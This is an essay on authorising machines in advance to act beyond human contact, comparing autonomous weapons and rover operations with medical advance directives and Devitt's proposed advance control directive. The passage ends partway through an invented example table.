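# Machine action authorised in advance by human command

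## What it means to authorise a machine in advance

Advance authorisation is a human decision, made before a machine sets out, to let it act later within stated limits. People rely on it when nobody can watch, approve or stop the machine at the moment it acts. The machine may be out of radio contact, react faster than a person can follow, or do work so slow and uneventful that no one could concentrate on it for weeks. Most writing on the subject concerns weapons, but advance authorisation also has civilian uses.

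NASA's Mars rover Curiosity is an example. When Mars passes behind the Sun as seen from Earth, hot ionised gas around the Sun can corrupt radio commands, so NASA stops sending them. Mars Daily's *Curiosity's Nevado Sajama postcard captures Mars on the eve of conjunction* gave the dates of one such silence as 27 December 2025 to 20 January 2026. During those weeks the rover was to run a plan its team had sent beforehand, with periodic environmental checks, measurements of argon in the atmosphere and some passive monitoring. NASA (2025) said on its mission blog that safety constraints had left room for very few activities in the last plan before the break. Before an earlier silence, an engineer at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory said in the laboratory's *For Moratorium on Sending Commands to Mars, Blame the Sun* that the Mars vehicles would go on "carrying out commands sent in advance", but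 that the rovers would not drive. In both cases, people decided in advance what the machines could do and ruled out some things they were able to do, presumably because no one would be able to help them.

More is at stake when other people have an interest in the place where the machine works. *Meaningful human command* (Devitt, 2023) describes a commander who sends a fleet of uncrewed underwater vehicles across a stretch of ocean. Even unarmed, the vehicles might damage a protected reef or stray into the territorial waters of a foreign state. If they are out of contact for weeks, this could happen long after the commander gave the order, with no human present. Devitt proposes a written "advance control directive", modelled on the documents in which patients decide on medical treatment for a time when they can no longer decide. The subject here is whether any such order can make the machine's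 later action legitimate, and on what conditions.

### In, on and out of the loop

The usual terms for human involvement come from human factors engineering, where a "human in the loop" is a person who is an integral part of a system. Three terms are now standard. With a human in the loop, the machine acts only after a human approves each action. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a human watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, no one can guide or stop the machine after its release.

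Hobbs and Li (2023), in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, match each arrangement to the conditions that suit it. Having a human approve every action works for separate decisions with long gaps between them, such as planning a trajectory. Supervision makes more sense where humans may decide too slowly. Leaving the human out may be appropriate where regular communication is impossible, as it is for the rover and the underwater fleet. Hobbs and Li also describe an autonomous system as one with "delegated and bounded authority" from a human, so on their account even a machine that no one can contact has only the authority a person gave it.

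Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) applied the three terms to weapons, but counted a supervised weapon as effectively out of the loop if the supervision was too limited to matter. The report cites an American gun system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar shells and gives its operator about half a second to override it. It also notes that people tend to trust an automated system even when they have evidence against it. An official label of "on the loop" may therefore be a poor guide to what the operator can do.

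A worse difficulty is that people who use these terms often don't say which loop they mean. *What does having a person "in the loop" actually mean?*, a training card prepared in collaboration with the British defence laboratory Dstl, illustrates this with the AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile in service since 1991. The pilot finds an aircraft on radar, determines that it is hostile and releases the missile. The missile flies to a set volume of space, switches on its own radar, picks up the aircraft and calculates the intercept. With the same missile, the pilot is in the loop if that means the decision to launch, but out of it if that means the guidance to the target.

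One can draw the loop around a single shot, a mission that may include many shots, or a whole campaign, and a human who is absent from the first may be present in the other two. Heyns (2017) accepts that humans remain in the "wider decision-making loop" even where an on-board computer determines whom to attack and when. Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, draws the loop much more narrowly. The US Air Force divides an attack into six steps (find, fix, track, target, engage and assess), and Asaro asks whether a system performs the "target" or the "engage" step without direct human control. Heyns and Asaro could therefore agree on all the facts about a weapon and still disagree about whether a human is in the loop. Much of the dispute over human control seems to be about where to draw the loop.

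The term "autonomous weapon" also has more than one meaning. It now most commonly means a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The US Department of Defense's definition, which Devitt adopts, expressly includes weapons whose operators can override them, so an autonomous weapon may well have a human on the loop. Human Rights Watch (2013) noted that this definition does not match its own preferred term, "fully autonomous weapon", which excludes systems under effective supervision. In 2012, it classed ship-mounted guns that fire by themselves at incoming missiles as merely "automatic". But the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that works to strengthen the law of war, counts them, along with mines, as autonomous weapons in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026).

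According to the ICRC, such weapons raise a special problem because the user cannot determine in advance who or what they will hit, or exactly when and where. Sensors trigger the strike when something in the surroundings fits a general "target profile", such as the shape or radar signature of a type of military vehicle. The user therefore authorises a class of possible strikes and learns afterwards which took place.

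### Where the authority comes from

The loop models describe where the human is when the machine acts. Advance authorisation concerns where the machine's permission to act came from, which can vary independently. A thief who seizes the controls of a remotely piloted drone is in the loop but has no authority. When Mars is behind the Sun, nobody is in the Curiosity rover's loop, yet everything in its plan has been approved by the people entitled to approve it. A system can therefore be out of the loop and still under command, which is the legal authority to give orders, with responsibility for what is done under them. Devitt also separates the two, writing that command can secure responsibility for a technology "without necessarily requiring constant direct control".

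*Autonomous control is human control*, a guest post on the ICRC's law and policy blog, argues that humans write the software that determines whether and when an autonomous weapon fires. Choosing between an ordinary weapon and an autonomous one therefore means choosing between a human decision made "live" and a decision process that humans defined earlier and a machine carries out, rather than between a human's decision and a machine's. The post allows that the character of the human decision may change, with operators making "broader, more policy-like decisions" instead of picking individual targets.

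This is right about where the behaviour originates, but human authorship does not by itself amount to permission. Every computer runs software that people wrote, including one that an unauthorised person has switched on. The programmer who defined the process and the commander who activates the weapon are also usually different people, and they may not know each other's assumptions. The earlier decision counts as authorisation only if somebody with the standing to decide understood roughly what the software would do where it would be used, and accepted that.

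*Operationalising human control*, an article on the military education site Grounded Curiosity, holds that human input in earlier phases "cannot substitute" for control in use, and suggests that militaries may have to design autonomous systems to run at human speed. By contrast, a US delegation to the international talks on autonomous weapons argued that people can put judgment into effect through automation, whereas an operator who reflexively presses a button to approve each recommended strike exercises "little, if any, judgment". *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020), which quotes the delegation, sorts the options into direct control, which depends on what a human can still do while the system runs, and indirect control, which depends on how far one can trust the system's performance. Advance authorisation gives up most direct control and has to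 make up for it with indirect control. The US example shows that a person approving each strike may add no judgment, but it doesn't show that an earlier decision adds enough, since that decision could be made with just as little.

### Four senses of "legitimate"

Writers who ask whether machine action is legitimate often mean different things. They may be asking whether the action is lawful, whether it is morally permissible, whether the person who ordered it was entitled to do so, or whether the people it affects accept it.

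Lawfulness in war depends chiefly on three principles: attacking only military targets (distinction), avoiding civilian harm that is excessive next to the military gain (proportionality), and taking care to spare civilians (precaution). In a 2011 doctrine note quoted in Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013), the British Ministry of Defence stated that an unmanned aircraft could fire based on its own sensor data, without asking a human, and that this would be "entirely legal" provided the controlling system could be shown to assess these principles properly. The ICRC instead puts the burden on the commander, who must make sure before activation that every strike the weapon might carry out would be lawful, across the whole area and period of its activity, allowing for all reasonably foreseeable changes in that time. On the ICRC's reading, advance authorisation can therefore be lawful, but only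 under strict constraints on the weapon and its surroundings, because the commander could not otherwise make this assessment.

An order can be lawful and still be morally wrong. The ICRC treats ethical concerns as something to address in addition to the law. Asaro separates the empirical question of whether a machine could make life-and-death decisions to an acceptable standard from the moral question of whether it ought to make them at all. Better sensors and software can change the answer only to the empirical question.

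The person who gives the order must also be entitled to give it. A junior officer who releases the underwater fleet without permission has issued an illegitimate order, even if the route is safe and no harm follows. It is less clear whether an entitled person can pass this authority on to a machine. Asaro argues that nobody, whatever their rank, can legitimately delegate the authority to initiate lethal force to an automated process.

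There is little evidence on whether people accept autonomous weapons. Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013) cites a survey of 1,000 Americans in which 55 per cent opposed them, including nearly 40 per cent of the whole sample who were strongly opposed. Opposition was highest among troops on active duty. The survey is old, and most respondents can have known the technology only by description. It also polled citizens of a country likely to use such weapons rather than the people most affected, who live where the weapons would search for targets.

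The four senses partly overlap. The Martens Clause, a provision of the Geneva Conventions, protects people under the "dictates of public conscience", and Human Rights Watch argued in 2012 that fully autonomous weapons would probably violate it. If so, widespread public rejection of these weapons would be a legal argument against them as well as a political one. It still helps to ask which sense a writer means, because writers often offer evidence for one sense as proof of another.

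### Conditions on the human decision

Later writers most need to answer the conditions that Asaro's article sets for a legitimate lethal decision. Asaro argues that a human must be involved in the decision, but that this is not sufficient. The person must also have enough time to deliberate, be suitably trained and well informed, and be accountable and responsible for the decision. Asaro imagines a poorly trained person watching a list of targets stream across a screen and pressing a button to authorise each one. Such a person "may be no better than an automaton". When a bad design reduces human judgment to a machine's level, Asaro blames the design and does not accept this as a reason to lower the standard or let a machine do the job instead.

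Most of these conditions are easier to meet in advance than in the moment. A commander planning a mission weeks ahead has more time to think than an operator with half a second. Training can come first, and a written order makes it easier to find the person responsible. Devitt opens with this passage from Asaro and asks whether people could meet its conditions outside real time. The condition on information is harder to meet in advance, because information goes out of date. Asaro also requires an informed and considered human decision "in each and every use of force", which advance authorisation may be unable to provide. Asaro argues that the law of war requires interpretation, and that the context in which people apply it can vary widely even within one day. A decision covering three weeks of possible strikes is a human decision, and may be a careful one, but Asaro and the defenders of advance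 authorisation disagree about whether it is a decision about each strike.

The phrase "meaningful human control" came out of the same worry. Article 36, a British campaigning organisation, used it in an April 2013 paper on UK policy. Article 36 (2016) claims to have coined the phrase, and the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, credits the organisation in *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014). The 2013 paper responded to a gap between two official statements. A defence minister had told the House of Lords in March 2013 that weapons "will always be under human control", while the ministry's doctrine note left room for attacks that no human had specifically approved. "Human control" was evidently vague enough to cover both, so Article 36 asked for meaningful control over individual attacks. This required adequate information about the target area and the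 weapon's effects, a positive action by a human operator to initiate the attack, and accountability for the outcome. Article 36 stated explicitly that setting certain parameters of the mission is not, by itself, sufficient human control.

Yet the organisation's second paper that year made some room for limits fixed beforehand. It discussed sensor-fused munitions, which a commander fires over a chosen area to strike the first object there that matches a programmed profile, such as the heat of a combat vehicle's engine. A tractor or a school bus might match too. But Article 36 reasoned that if the area is small and fixed and the time window short, one should expect the commander to know what else is at risk and to be able to apply the law. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, left open how distant in time a human may be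 from the act, but they required that a person start the process while the information behind the decision "is still relevant", and that some system, process or human be able to intervene in time. The relevance requirement is probably the most useful test in the early literature, because it ties the permissible delay to how fast the surroundings change. The delay can be long on Mars but may be only minutes on a road with civilian traffic. There is still dispute over what meaningful control requires. Some hold that limits set before launch can supply it, and the United States prefers the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment".

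### Five questions for each case

The cases that follow range from hospital wards to minefields and trading software, and five questions make it possible to compare them.

1. Who authorised the action? The answer should identify a person or body with the standing to decide, and should separate whoever wrote the software from whoever put it to use.

2. What did they fix beforehand? Place, time, type of target and equipment are the usual limits. For the rover, the limits were on movement and on the use of its arm. For the sensor-fused munition, they are a patch of ground and a heat signature.

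3. How long did the permission last? UNIDIR suggested time limits for long missions at sea where communication is difficult or impossible, and then raised two doubts about its own suggestion. Operators might simply reactivate the system each time the limit ran out, and it is hard to see how anyone could verify that a system beyond radio range had really stopped.

4. What happened when circumstances changed? The order may have foreseen the change, or told the machine to stop or ask for help. It may also have been silent, in which case the machine carried on under a permission that its author might no longer have given.

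5. Who answered for the result? Human Rights Watch considered the commander, the programmer, the manufacturer and the robot itself, and found each of them unsatisfactory: blaming any of the humans would be difficult and arguably unfair, and nobody can punish a robot. Philosophers call a harm for which no human can fairly bear responsibility a responsibility gap. A commander's signature on an order settles whom to ask first, though it may still be unfair to blame the commander for something that nobody could have foreseen on the day of signing.

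## Advance care directives in medicine

Advance care directives, which Devitt took as a model, emerged in the 1970s as a way for patients to resist unwanted treatment near the end of life, such as tube feeding or resuscitation. Doctors, courts and researchers have had decades to find out how well the directives work, and much of what they found is discouraging.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* distinguishes two types of advance directive. In one, the patient names a surrogate to decide on their behalf. In the other, often called a living will, the patient leaves instructions, for example not to prolong their life in a persistent vegetative state. Some forms combine the two.

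### From conversation to bedside

Ideally, a directive begins with a conversation. *What's Wrong With Advance Care Planning?* (Morrison, Meier and Arnold, 2021) describes advance care planning as a process in which adults work out their values and goals, choose someone they trust to decide for them, and record their wishes so that others can act on them later. The conversations can be short and superficial. *Enough* (Fagerlin and Schneider, 2004), a review of the evidence on living wills, cites a study in which experienced doctors discussed directives with patients who were over 65 or seriously ill. The doctors knew that researchers were taping them, yet the median discussion lasted 5.6 minutes, and the doctors talked for most of it. They asked what patients would want if they became "very, very sick", and focused on the most hopeful and most hopeless cases rather than the more common, less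 clear ones in between.

The patient completes a form, which may sit in a drawer for years. Fagerlin and Schneider write that living wills "are not self-executing". When the patient falls ill, doctors and relatives have to judge, often in a hurry, whether the patient can still decide for themselves, whether the situation described in the form has arisen, and what the form requires. Any of these judgments can be wrong.

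### What makes a directive binding

In English law, the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* lets adults refuse a specified treatment in advance if they have the capacity to do so. No one can demand a treatment in advance, but doctors should consider such a request as evidence of the patient's wishes. In the discussion paper *Advance Decisions*, the English barrister Ruck Keene (2026) explains how courts have read the Act.

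On this account, a refusal made without capacity is not an advance decision. Ruck Keene suggests that the patient must understand the treatments, the circumstances in which the refusal applies and the consequences, including death if the treatment sustains life. The patient must also understand that the refusal may bind doctors later, even if the patient is by then indicating that they want the treatment. In a 2012 case, a 32-year-old woman with severe anorexia had signed a refusal of life-prolonging treatment. The judge held that courts should not uphold such a refusal where the evidence of capacity is "doubtful or equivocal".

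The law is less clear about how much information the patient needs. Before the Act, an English judge thought it necessary to ask what the patient had known when refusing. Ruck Keene argues that ignorance now matters only if it means the patient did not understand the decision. In 2009 an Australian judge similarly held that a clear refusal is not invalid simply because nobody gave the patient adequate information. A competent patient can refuse immediate treatment for religious reasons, or for no apparent reason, so it would be odd to demand more of an advance refusal.

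The refusal must also be voluntary, so one made under duress does not count. The Act does not expressly mention undue influence, but Ruck Keene strongly suspects that courts would find a way to set aside a refusal that a vulnerable person made under pressure.

Finally, the refusal has to fit the situation. Under section 25 of the Act, it does not apply if the treatment is a different one, if circumstances the patient specified are absent, or if there are reasonable grounds to believe that something has happened which the patient did not anticipate and which would have changed the decision. A refusal of life-sustaining treatment must be written, signed and witnessed, and must state that it applies even if life is at risk. One cancer patient gave a relative a signed and fairly detailed letter refusing invasive treatment, but it did not bind his doctors because it had not been witnessed.

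The Act sets no expiry date, and the case of a man known as XB suggests why adding one can be dangerous. XB had motor neurone disease and could communicate only by moving his eyes. His refusal of life support was recorded on a form from the internet with a box marked "valid until", and a professional had filled in a date without discussing it with him. Doubts about how XB had given his consent took more than a month to investigate, and the case reached court only days before the date on the form. If the date had applied, his decision would have lapsed while he was conscious and alert but unable to make another. The judge found that XB had never agreed to a time limit.

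A valid and applicable refusal has the same effect as one the patient makes at the bedside. Doctors in real doubt can keep the patient alive while a court decides. Doctors who treat a patient against a binding refusal may be liable, though the Act does not spell out how. One hospital trust gave Brenda Grant artificial nutrition and hydration for 22 months against her directive, and later paid her family £45,000 to settle their claim.

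### Dworkin and Dresser

The harder legal case is a patient who refused treatment while competent and now, with dementia, seems to want it. The best-known argument for following the directive is in the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's *Autonomy and the Demented Self* (1986). If we respect people's choices because they usually know best what is good for them, Dworkin argues, directives have little authority, since people are poor judges of circumstances they have never been in. He prefers another reason for respecting choices, that autonomy lets people shape their lives according to their own values. On this view, a living will is a judgment about the character of a whole life, including its last stage, and someone who cannot make that judgment binding lacks control over part of their life.

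Dworkin tests this with a Jehovah's Witness who has signed a document refusing blood transfusions, even if he should later ask for one. Suppose he needs blood and, while still competent, pleads for it. Dworkin thinks we should give it to him, because the plea is a fresh exercise of autonomy. Now suppose the accident that made him need blood has also left him temporarily deranged, and he will be appalled on recovering to learn that he received it. Dworkin thinks the transfusion would then violate his autonomy, although he is asking for it. Dworkin concludes that the cases differ in whether the man still has the capacity to countermand his earlier decision. His later regret doesn't explain the difference, Dworkin points out, because we would give blood to the competent man even if we were sure he would regret it tomorrow.

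A person with serious dementia has lost that capacity, so Dworkin holds that autonomy "unambiguously requires" others to refuse pleas for treatment that the person rejected while competent. Dworkin accepts that we may be unable to bring ourselves to do this, and that there may be good reasons not to, but insists that we would then be violating the patient's autonomy. The argument covers only people who made a decision with such circumstances in mind. It also assumes that the patient is still the same person, and Dworkin concedes that many of the conclusions would not hold if this were false.

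The argument seems weakest in the step from the Witness to dementia. The example of the competent man shows that future regret is not enough to override a plea, but it doesn't show that lost capacity is enough when there will be no regret. The deranged Witness will recover and find that others have wronged him, whereas the patient with dementia will not recover, and the only person who will suffer from the decision is the one now asking to live.

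Rebecca Dresser, a legal scholar, puts that patient first. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dresser argued in 1986 that decisions about care can affect only the present and the future, so serving interests the patient no longer has is useless. Dresser also questioned whether someone whose psychology has changed so drastically is still the person who signed. *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives* (Dresser 2018) adds that people tend to overestimate how much illness or injury will harm their well-being, and that many patients with dementia adapt to lives they once thought they would not want. These patients may also have forgotten the values behind the directive. Dresser would keep directives but limit their power where following them would harm a patient who can still enjoy life.

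In a later book, Dworkin replied to the point about past interests. Some interests are in having certain experiences, and these do lapse, so there is no point in giving an adult the dolls they enjoyed as a child. But people also have "critical" interests in things they value happening, whether or not they experience them. A sailor may care that a wooden boat survives, and we can preserve it for the sailor's sake even after the sailor dies. Dworkin would say the same of a wish not to spend the end of one's life with dementia.

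Other philosophers have mostly disputed how much capacity patients need for their present wishes to override an earlier directive. Agnieszka Jaworska thinks it is enough that patients still value things, such as their family, even if they are too confused to act on those values without help. Seana Shiffrin requires less, only that patients can still make choices and exercise a will. Walsh, in *Cognitive Transformation, Dementia, and the Moral Weight of Advance Directives*, notes that clinicians tend to side with the patient in front of them, while philosophers have tended to side with the directive.

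English courts take a position between Dworkin's and Dresser's. A refusal lapses if the patient has done anything "clearly inconsistent" with the refusal remaining their fixed decision. In 2021 a judge ruled that this can include words as well as actions, even after the patient has lost capacity. Dworkin's argument does not allow for that. But the judge also warned courts not to strain to find an inconsistency, and in an earlier case another judge thought that fleeting remarks in favour of treatment would not be enough.

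### Why directives fail

Even if Dworkin is right that the document should prevail, it must still record what the patient wanted, cover the situation that arises and reach the people who decide. Fagerlin and Schneider conclude that living wills do none of this reliably. They are openly hostile to living wills as a policy, and their figures are more than twenty years old, but their review helps separate kinds of failure that people often lump together.

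Some directives fail because patients change their minds. Fagerlin and Schneider cite a meta-analysis of eleven studies in which, on average, 71 per cent of preferences about life-sustaining treatment stayed the same, over periods as short as two years. The figure ranged from 57 to 89 per cent between studies. In another study, patients' desire for such treatment fell after a stay in hospital and was almost back to its original level three to six months later, so the date of signing could matter a good deal. A patient who is still competent can revise the document, but people often fail to notice that their views have changed.

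Other patients may never have had a settled preference. Researchers described the same treatment to 201 older people in different ways. Twelve per cent chose it when the description was negative, 18 per cent when the wording came from a directive already in use, and 30 per cent when the description was positive. More than three quarters changed their answer at least once. Updating a directive would not solve this problem, because these people's answers changed with the wording, not with time.

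A directive can also fail because it does not cover the situation that arises, even if the patient's wishes have not changed since signing it. Fagerlin and Schneider compare writing a living will to drafting a statute, because the writer has to work out the rule, imagine every situation in which it might apply, and find words that cover only those situations. Early forms were too general to guide anyone. The long questionnaires that replaced them covered more situations than patients could understand. Later forms recorded the patient's general values and left others to infer treatment choices from them.

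Even a well-chosen condition may be hard to recognise when it arises. Living wills typically take effect when a patient is dying, but on the day before death the median patient with heart failure still has a 50 per cent chance of living another six months. One research team found that doctors and families did not treat directives as applicable until the patient was "absolutely, hopelessly ill", by which time further treatment already looked pointless.

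Sometimes nobody consults the directive. In a study of 182 patients who had completed living wills before admission to hospital, only 26 per cent of their hospital charts recorded the directive accurately, and 16 per cent contained the form. In another study, 35 per cent of nursing home patients who moved to hospital had their living wills with them. Often the patient has no written directive. *Translation of patients' advance directives in intensive care units*, a 2023 review, includes a study of intensive care in 36 countries in which only 9 per cent of the patients who died or had their treatment limited had one.

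Doctors who read a directive may still not follow all of it. In one study, the patient had left specific instructions, named a surrogate and talked to a doctor beforehand. All the doctors would withhold resuscitation, but only 80 per cent would withhold antibiotics and 13 per cent would withhold pain medication.

Relatives fill the gaps imperfectly. Across many studies, they correctly predicted the patient's choices about 70 per cent of the time. In a randomised trial, consulting the patient's living will did not make relatives' predictions more accurate, even when they discussed it with the patient just beforehand. In a later trial, *Do surrogates predict patient preferences more accurately after a physician-led discussion*, a doctor led the discussion. Agreement held steady or improved on all twelve questions, but the gains were not statistically significant. Emergency doctors, who had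 never met the patient, did predict more accurately with a living will, so directives may help most when the person deciding knows least about the patient.

### Trials of advance care planning

Even if each step often fails, the process as a whole may still help. The best-known early test was SUPPORT, an American study of seriously ill hospital patients published in 1995. According to *Efficacy of a Communication-Priming Intervention on Documented Goals-of-Care Discussions in Hospitalized Patients*, SUPPORT found widespread shortcomings in how patients' treatment preferences were communicated, then tested a remedy with several parts, including better information for doctors about prognosis. Fagerlin and Schneider write that the effort consumed enormous resources and made "dismayingly little difference", apart from greater satisfaction with decisions. Because SUPPORT tested a package rather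 than directives alone, it is stronger evidence against the hope that better information will change care than against directives themselves. In addition, 78 per cent of its patients preferred to leave the final decision on resuscitation to their family and doctor, which is one reason to doubt how many people want their instructions to be final.

Morrison, Meier and Arnold, all doctors in geriatrics or palliative care, made the fullest case against advance care planning. They cite a 2018 overview of 80 systematic reviews, covering about 1,600 articles, which found no evidence that planning influenced decisions at the end of life or made patients more likely to receive care in line with their goals. They also cite five large randomised trials of 1,117 cancer patients, 12,479 nursing home residents, 759 older adults in primary care, 515 seriously ill outpatients and 282 people with heart failure.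 None found a meaningful difference from usual care in patients' use of health care, their quality of life or how well their care matched their goals. They argue that this is because planning depends on eight steps, from patients being able to say what they would want in a hypothetical future to health systems being willing to pay for it, and that real conditions rarely satisfy them all.

They also think that planning can do harm. It takes money and attention from other care, and in overwhelmed hospitals during the COVID-19 pandemic, staff sometimes followed written documents instead of talking to patients or their surrogates. Like Fagerlin and Schneider, they would rather have patients name a surrogate, and would put the effort into helping surrogates and doctors make decisions when the need arises.

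Korfage, Carreras and colleagues (2020), in *Advance care planning in patients with advanced cancer*, reported a trial at 23 hospitals in six countries. Patients who had planning conversations with trained facilitators were more likely to have a directive on file and used specialist palliative care more often. Their quality of life, symptoms and satisfaction were no better after about twelve weeks, and they had as many hospital admissions over a year. The planning had plainly taken place, so poor delivery can't fully explain these results. But a directive matters only once a patient can no longer decide, and many of these patients presumably still could at twelve weeks, so their quality of life then is a poor test of whether doctors later followed the document.

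In an editorial, Morrison called advance care planning "clear, simple, and wrong". Montgomery, Hickman and colleagues, who defend planning, conceded in *Response to Morrison, Advance Directives/Care Planning* that they were at least as disappointed as Morrison in the state of the science, but they thought planning unclear, complex and possibly right. Other advocates concede that planning may not be sufficient for good care at the end of life, but say it is necessary. Planning may also benefit the family. In one study that Fagerlin and Schneider cite, living wills eased the distress of people who had recently withdrawn life support from a relative.

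Susan Hickman, one of the letter's signatories, later led a large trial that trained existing nursing home staff to hold planning conversations. *Outcomes of a Pragmatic Randomized Clinical Trial* (Hickman, Stump and colleagues, 2025) compares 64 homes that had the programme with 64 that did not. Among residents with dementia, hospital transfers were about 9 per cent lower in homes with the programme, but the margin of uncertainty ran from 21 per cent lower to 5 per cent higher. Staff had held conversations with only 21 per cent of these residents. The trial could easily have missed a modest benefit, but such low reach in a funded programme is itself a reason to doubt planning as a general policy.

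Recent reviews give the defenders some support. *Nursing Roles in Early Integration of Palliative and Supportive Care for Adults* (2026) describes a trial of 672 patients in which nurse-led care raised the share who completed a directive from 18.1 to 43.2 per cent. This shows that more people complete directives when nurses help them, but not that the directives change anything later. *Digital Decision Aids to Support Decision-Making in Palliative and End-of-Life Dementia Care* (2025) found that video aids improved agreement between patients, families and staff on the goals of care in the short term, but the effect did not reliably last. *Advances in End-of-Life Care in Canada* (2026) credits planning with a better match between patients' priorities and their care, but cites a nursing association's guidance rather than a trial. On balance, planning seems to produce more conversations and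 documents, but there is still little sign that it changes the treatment people receive.

### Directives and other orders for later execution

Anyone who gives an order to be carried out later faces much the same task as a patient writing an advance directive. They need the authority to give the order and an understanding of what they are ordering. They have to describe a situation that has not yet arisen, in terms that the person or machine carrying out the order can recognise. They also have to decide how long the order lasts and what will cancel it once they can no longer be asked. Critics of advance directives would solve most of these problems by appointing a surrogate who can judge at the time, but that does not help when nobody can be reached.

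In an advance directive, unlike many other orders, the patient decides about their own body. This is probably why the law can be so undemanding about the patient's information and reasons. A Jehovah's Witness may refuse blood for reasons the doctors think mistaken, and die as a result, but may not refuse it on a neighbour's behalf. Even in medicine, Dresser's objection has force because dementia can make the later patient seem like a different person. When an order puts strangers at risk, the objection needs no theory of personal identity, because the people who bear the consequences never agreed to it.

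## Devitt's proposal: the advance control directive

S. Kate Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, proposed a military version of the advance care directive. She knew that the evidence on the medical version was discouraging, and writes that anyone who wants to deploy autonomous systems in confusing conflicts ought to take it seriously. She still thinks that directives for machines may work better, for two reasons. A commander can restrict a machine to the few functions that people are able to plan for, and the machine will not change its mind about what it has been told to do. The second reason is weaker than it looks, because in medicine the person whose mind changes is the one who wrote the directive. A commander who writes one may well think differently a week later and have no way to tell the machine.

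Devitt also considers the objection that commanders, unlike patients, do not put their own bodies at risk when they sign. She replies that they risk legal liability and "moral injury", the lasting distress of having taken part in something they believe was wrong. These risks give a commander a reason to take care, but they don't mean that the people in the machine's path have consented. The authority has to come from somewhere else, and Devitt looks for it in military command.

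### Many, fast and slow

The handbook containing Devitt's chapter opens with *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems* (Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues, 2024), which begins its list of threats to human control with differences in speed. In all its examples of these differences, the machine is too fast. A driver, for instance, has too little time to take over from a car, and a drone pilot has a split second to decide on a strike. Devitt adds two other problems.

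People can struggle to supervise machines that are very fast, very numerous or very slow. The fast systems Devitt has in mind include software that counters cyberattacks and weapons that fire at incoming missiles. Each drone in a swarm might move slowly enough for a person to follow, but nobody can follow hundreds at once. An underwater vehicle may cross deep water at a few knots for weeks with nothing to report, and research on boredom suggests that the mind of anyone watching it will wander.

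A fighter pilot can practise until a quick response becomes automatic, but Devitt argues that reflective reasoning can't be hurried in the same way. If a decision needs reflective reasoning, people have to do that reasoning when they have time to think slowly.

Devitt's remedy is to change the speed of events in simulation. She notes that most research on human attention has studied people in real time, which is why it recommends better displays or a different division of tasks. She would slow a simulated cyber defence enough for the commander to work through each decision and the probabilities behind it, and speed up a long patrol so that the quiet weeks pass quickly and the decisions come closer together. Swarm simulations would run many times at high speed under different risks, and people would study the range of results and write guidance from it.

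With the slowed-down cyber defence, the commander can examine individual decisions, though only simulated ones. With the swarm, the commander mostly sees patterns across many runs and approves a policy. The remedy probably suits slow systems best, because a patrol of several weeks may contain only a few decisions that need much thought, and a commander could rehearse all of them several times.

Devitt also argues on psychological grounds that people can take responsibility for delayed actions. Someone who plants a garden feels responsible for the harvest six months later, but people who watch machines outpace them may feel powerless, and fear of blame may keep them from intervening even when things are going badly. The garden example gives this argument limited support, because a gardener can still intervene before the harvest, for example by watering the plants.

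Simulations can also deliberately degrade information. Devitt describes a method by Tryhorn and colleagues (2021) that adds errors to sensor readings and delays or corrupts messages in a wargame. Units that receive late or false data then carry out orders in ways the commander did not intend. Devitt takes this as a sign that suitable simulators are within reach, but acknowledges that the software needs more work before anyone can begin to verify it.

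### From rehearsal to review

Devitt calls the preparation "advance control planning". The commander works with lawyers, simulation experts, decision scientists and people who know the technology and the operation. Together they run scenarios in a digital copy of the place where the machine will act. They use the results to set the machine's options, the conditions that trigger each one and the limits on all of them. They also check that the machine has received its orders and interprets them properly. The commander then signs the directive, and the machine sets out.

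The machine records what it does while out of contact and sends the record when communication resumes. Reviewers use it to judge the operation and improve the next plan. The first directive for a new system might take a lot of work, but Devitt expects militaries to build a library of documents that they can update. That would save time, but it would also make it tempting to sign last year's directive with only the dates changed. Elsewhere in the chapter, she warns against making serious decisions through a "box ticking ritual".

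To show how the work divides between people and machine, Devitt goes through eight functions of command that the historian Martin van Creveld set out in 1985. One is collecting information, for which staff assemble beforehand what they know about their own forces, the enemy, and the likely weather and terrain. The machine later gathers live data and looks for differences from this baseline. Another is assessing the situation, for which experts work through scenarios in simulation. The machine later compares its sensor data with the scenarios in the directive. A third is making decisions. People fix the options and triggers in advance, and the machine applies them to the conditions it finds. If it unexpectedly loses fuel, for example, it plans for a shorter range.

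The assessment seems the most fragile of these steps, because well-chosen options are no use if the machine misidentifies the scenario. In Devitt's example, the sensor on a ground vehicle reports with 95 per cent confidence that there is an enemy truck ahead. The figure describes how well the image fits the machine's model, which may not match the world. The "truck" could be cardboard wheels that an enemy has set out to fool the sensor, or fog could be making every vehicle look like a truck. Devitt concedes that it can be very difficult to know in advance when a system will be untrustworthy. The machine also has to determine whether its directive applies without the doctors and relatives who make that judgement for a patient's directive.

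### A directive for a survey vehicle

Devitt lists nine things a directive might contain and leaves the details to each state. The table applies them to an invented case, a small unarmed vehicle that maps the seabed for three weeks. Militaries are currently interested in such vehicles. According to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and Escalation Risks in AUKUS Pillar II*, Australia, Britain and the United States announced a joint project in May 2026 to build AI-enabled equipment for uncrewed undersea vehicles, and expect the first deliveries from 2027.

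| Proposed content | Invented entry for the survey vehicle |
|---|---|
| 1. General description of the capability | Speed 3 knots, endurance 25 days. Surfaces daily to fix its position and look around by camera. Can transmit at the surface, but normally stays silent |
| 2. Operational context | Open water inside a marked box, at least 5 km from the reef and from foreign territorial waters |
| 3. Authorised missions and limits | Map the seabed and return by day 21. Touch nothing |
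| 4. Governance and legal obligations | Law of the sea, rules protecting the reef, national policy on AI |
| 5. Commander's goals, risk preferences and values | Abandon the survey rather than enter foreign waters. Saving life comes before secrecy |
| 6. Lines of responsibility | Manufacturer: navigation software works as specified. Commander: route, dates and priorities |
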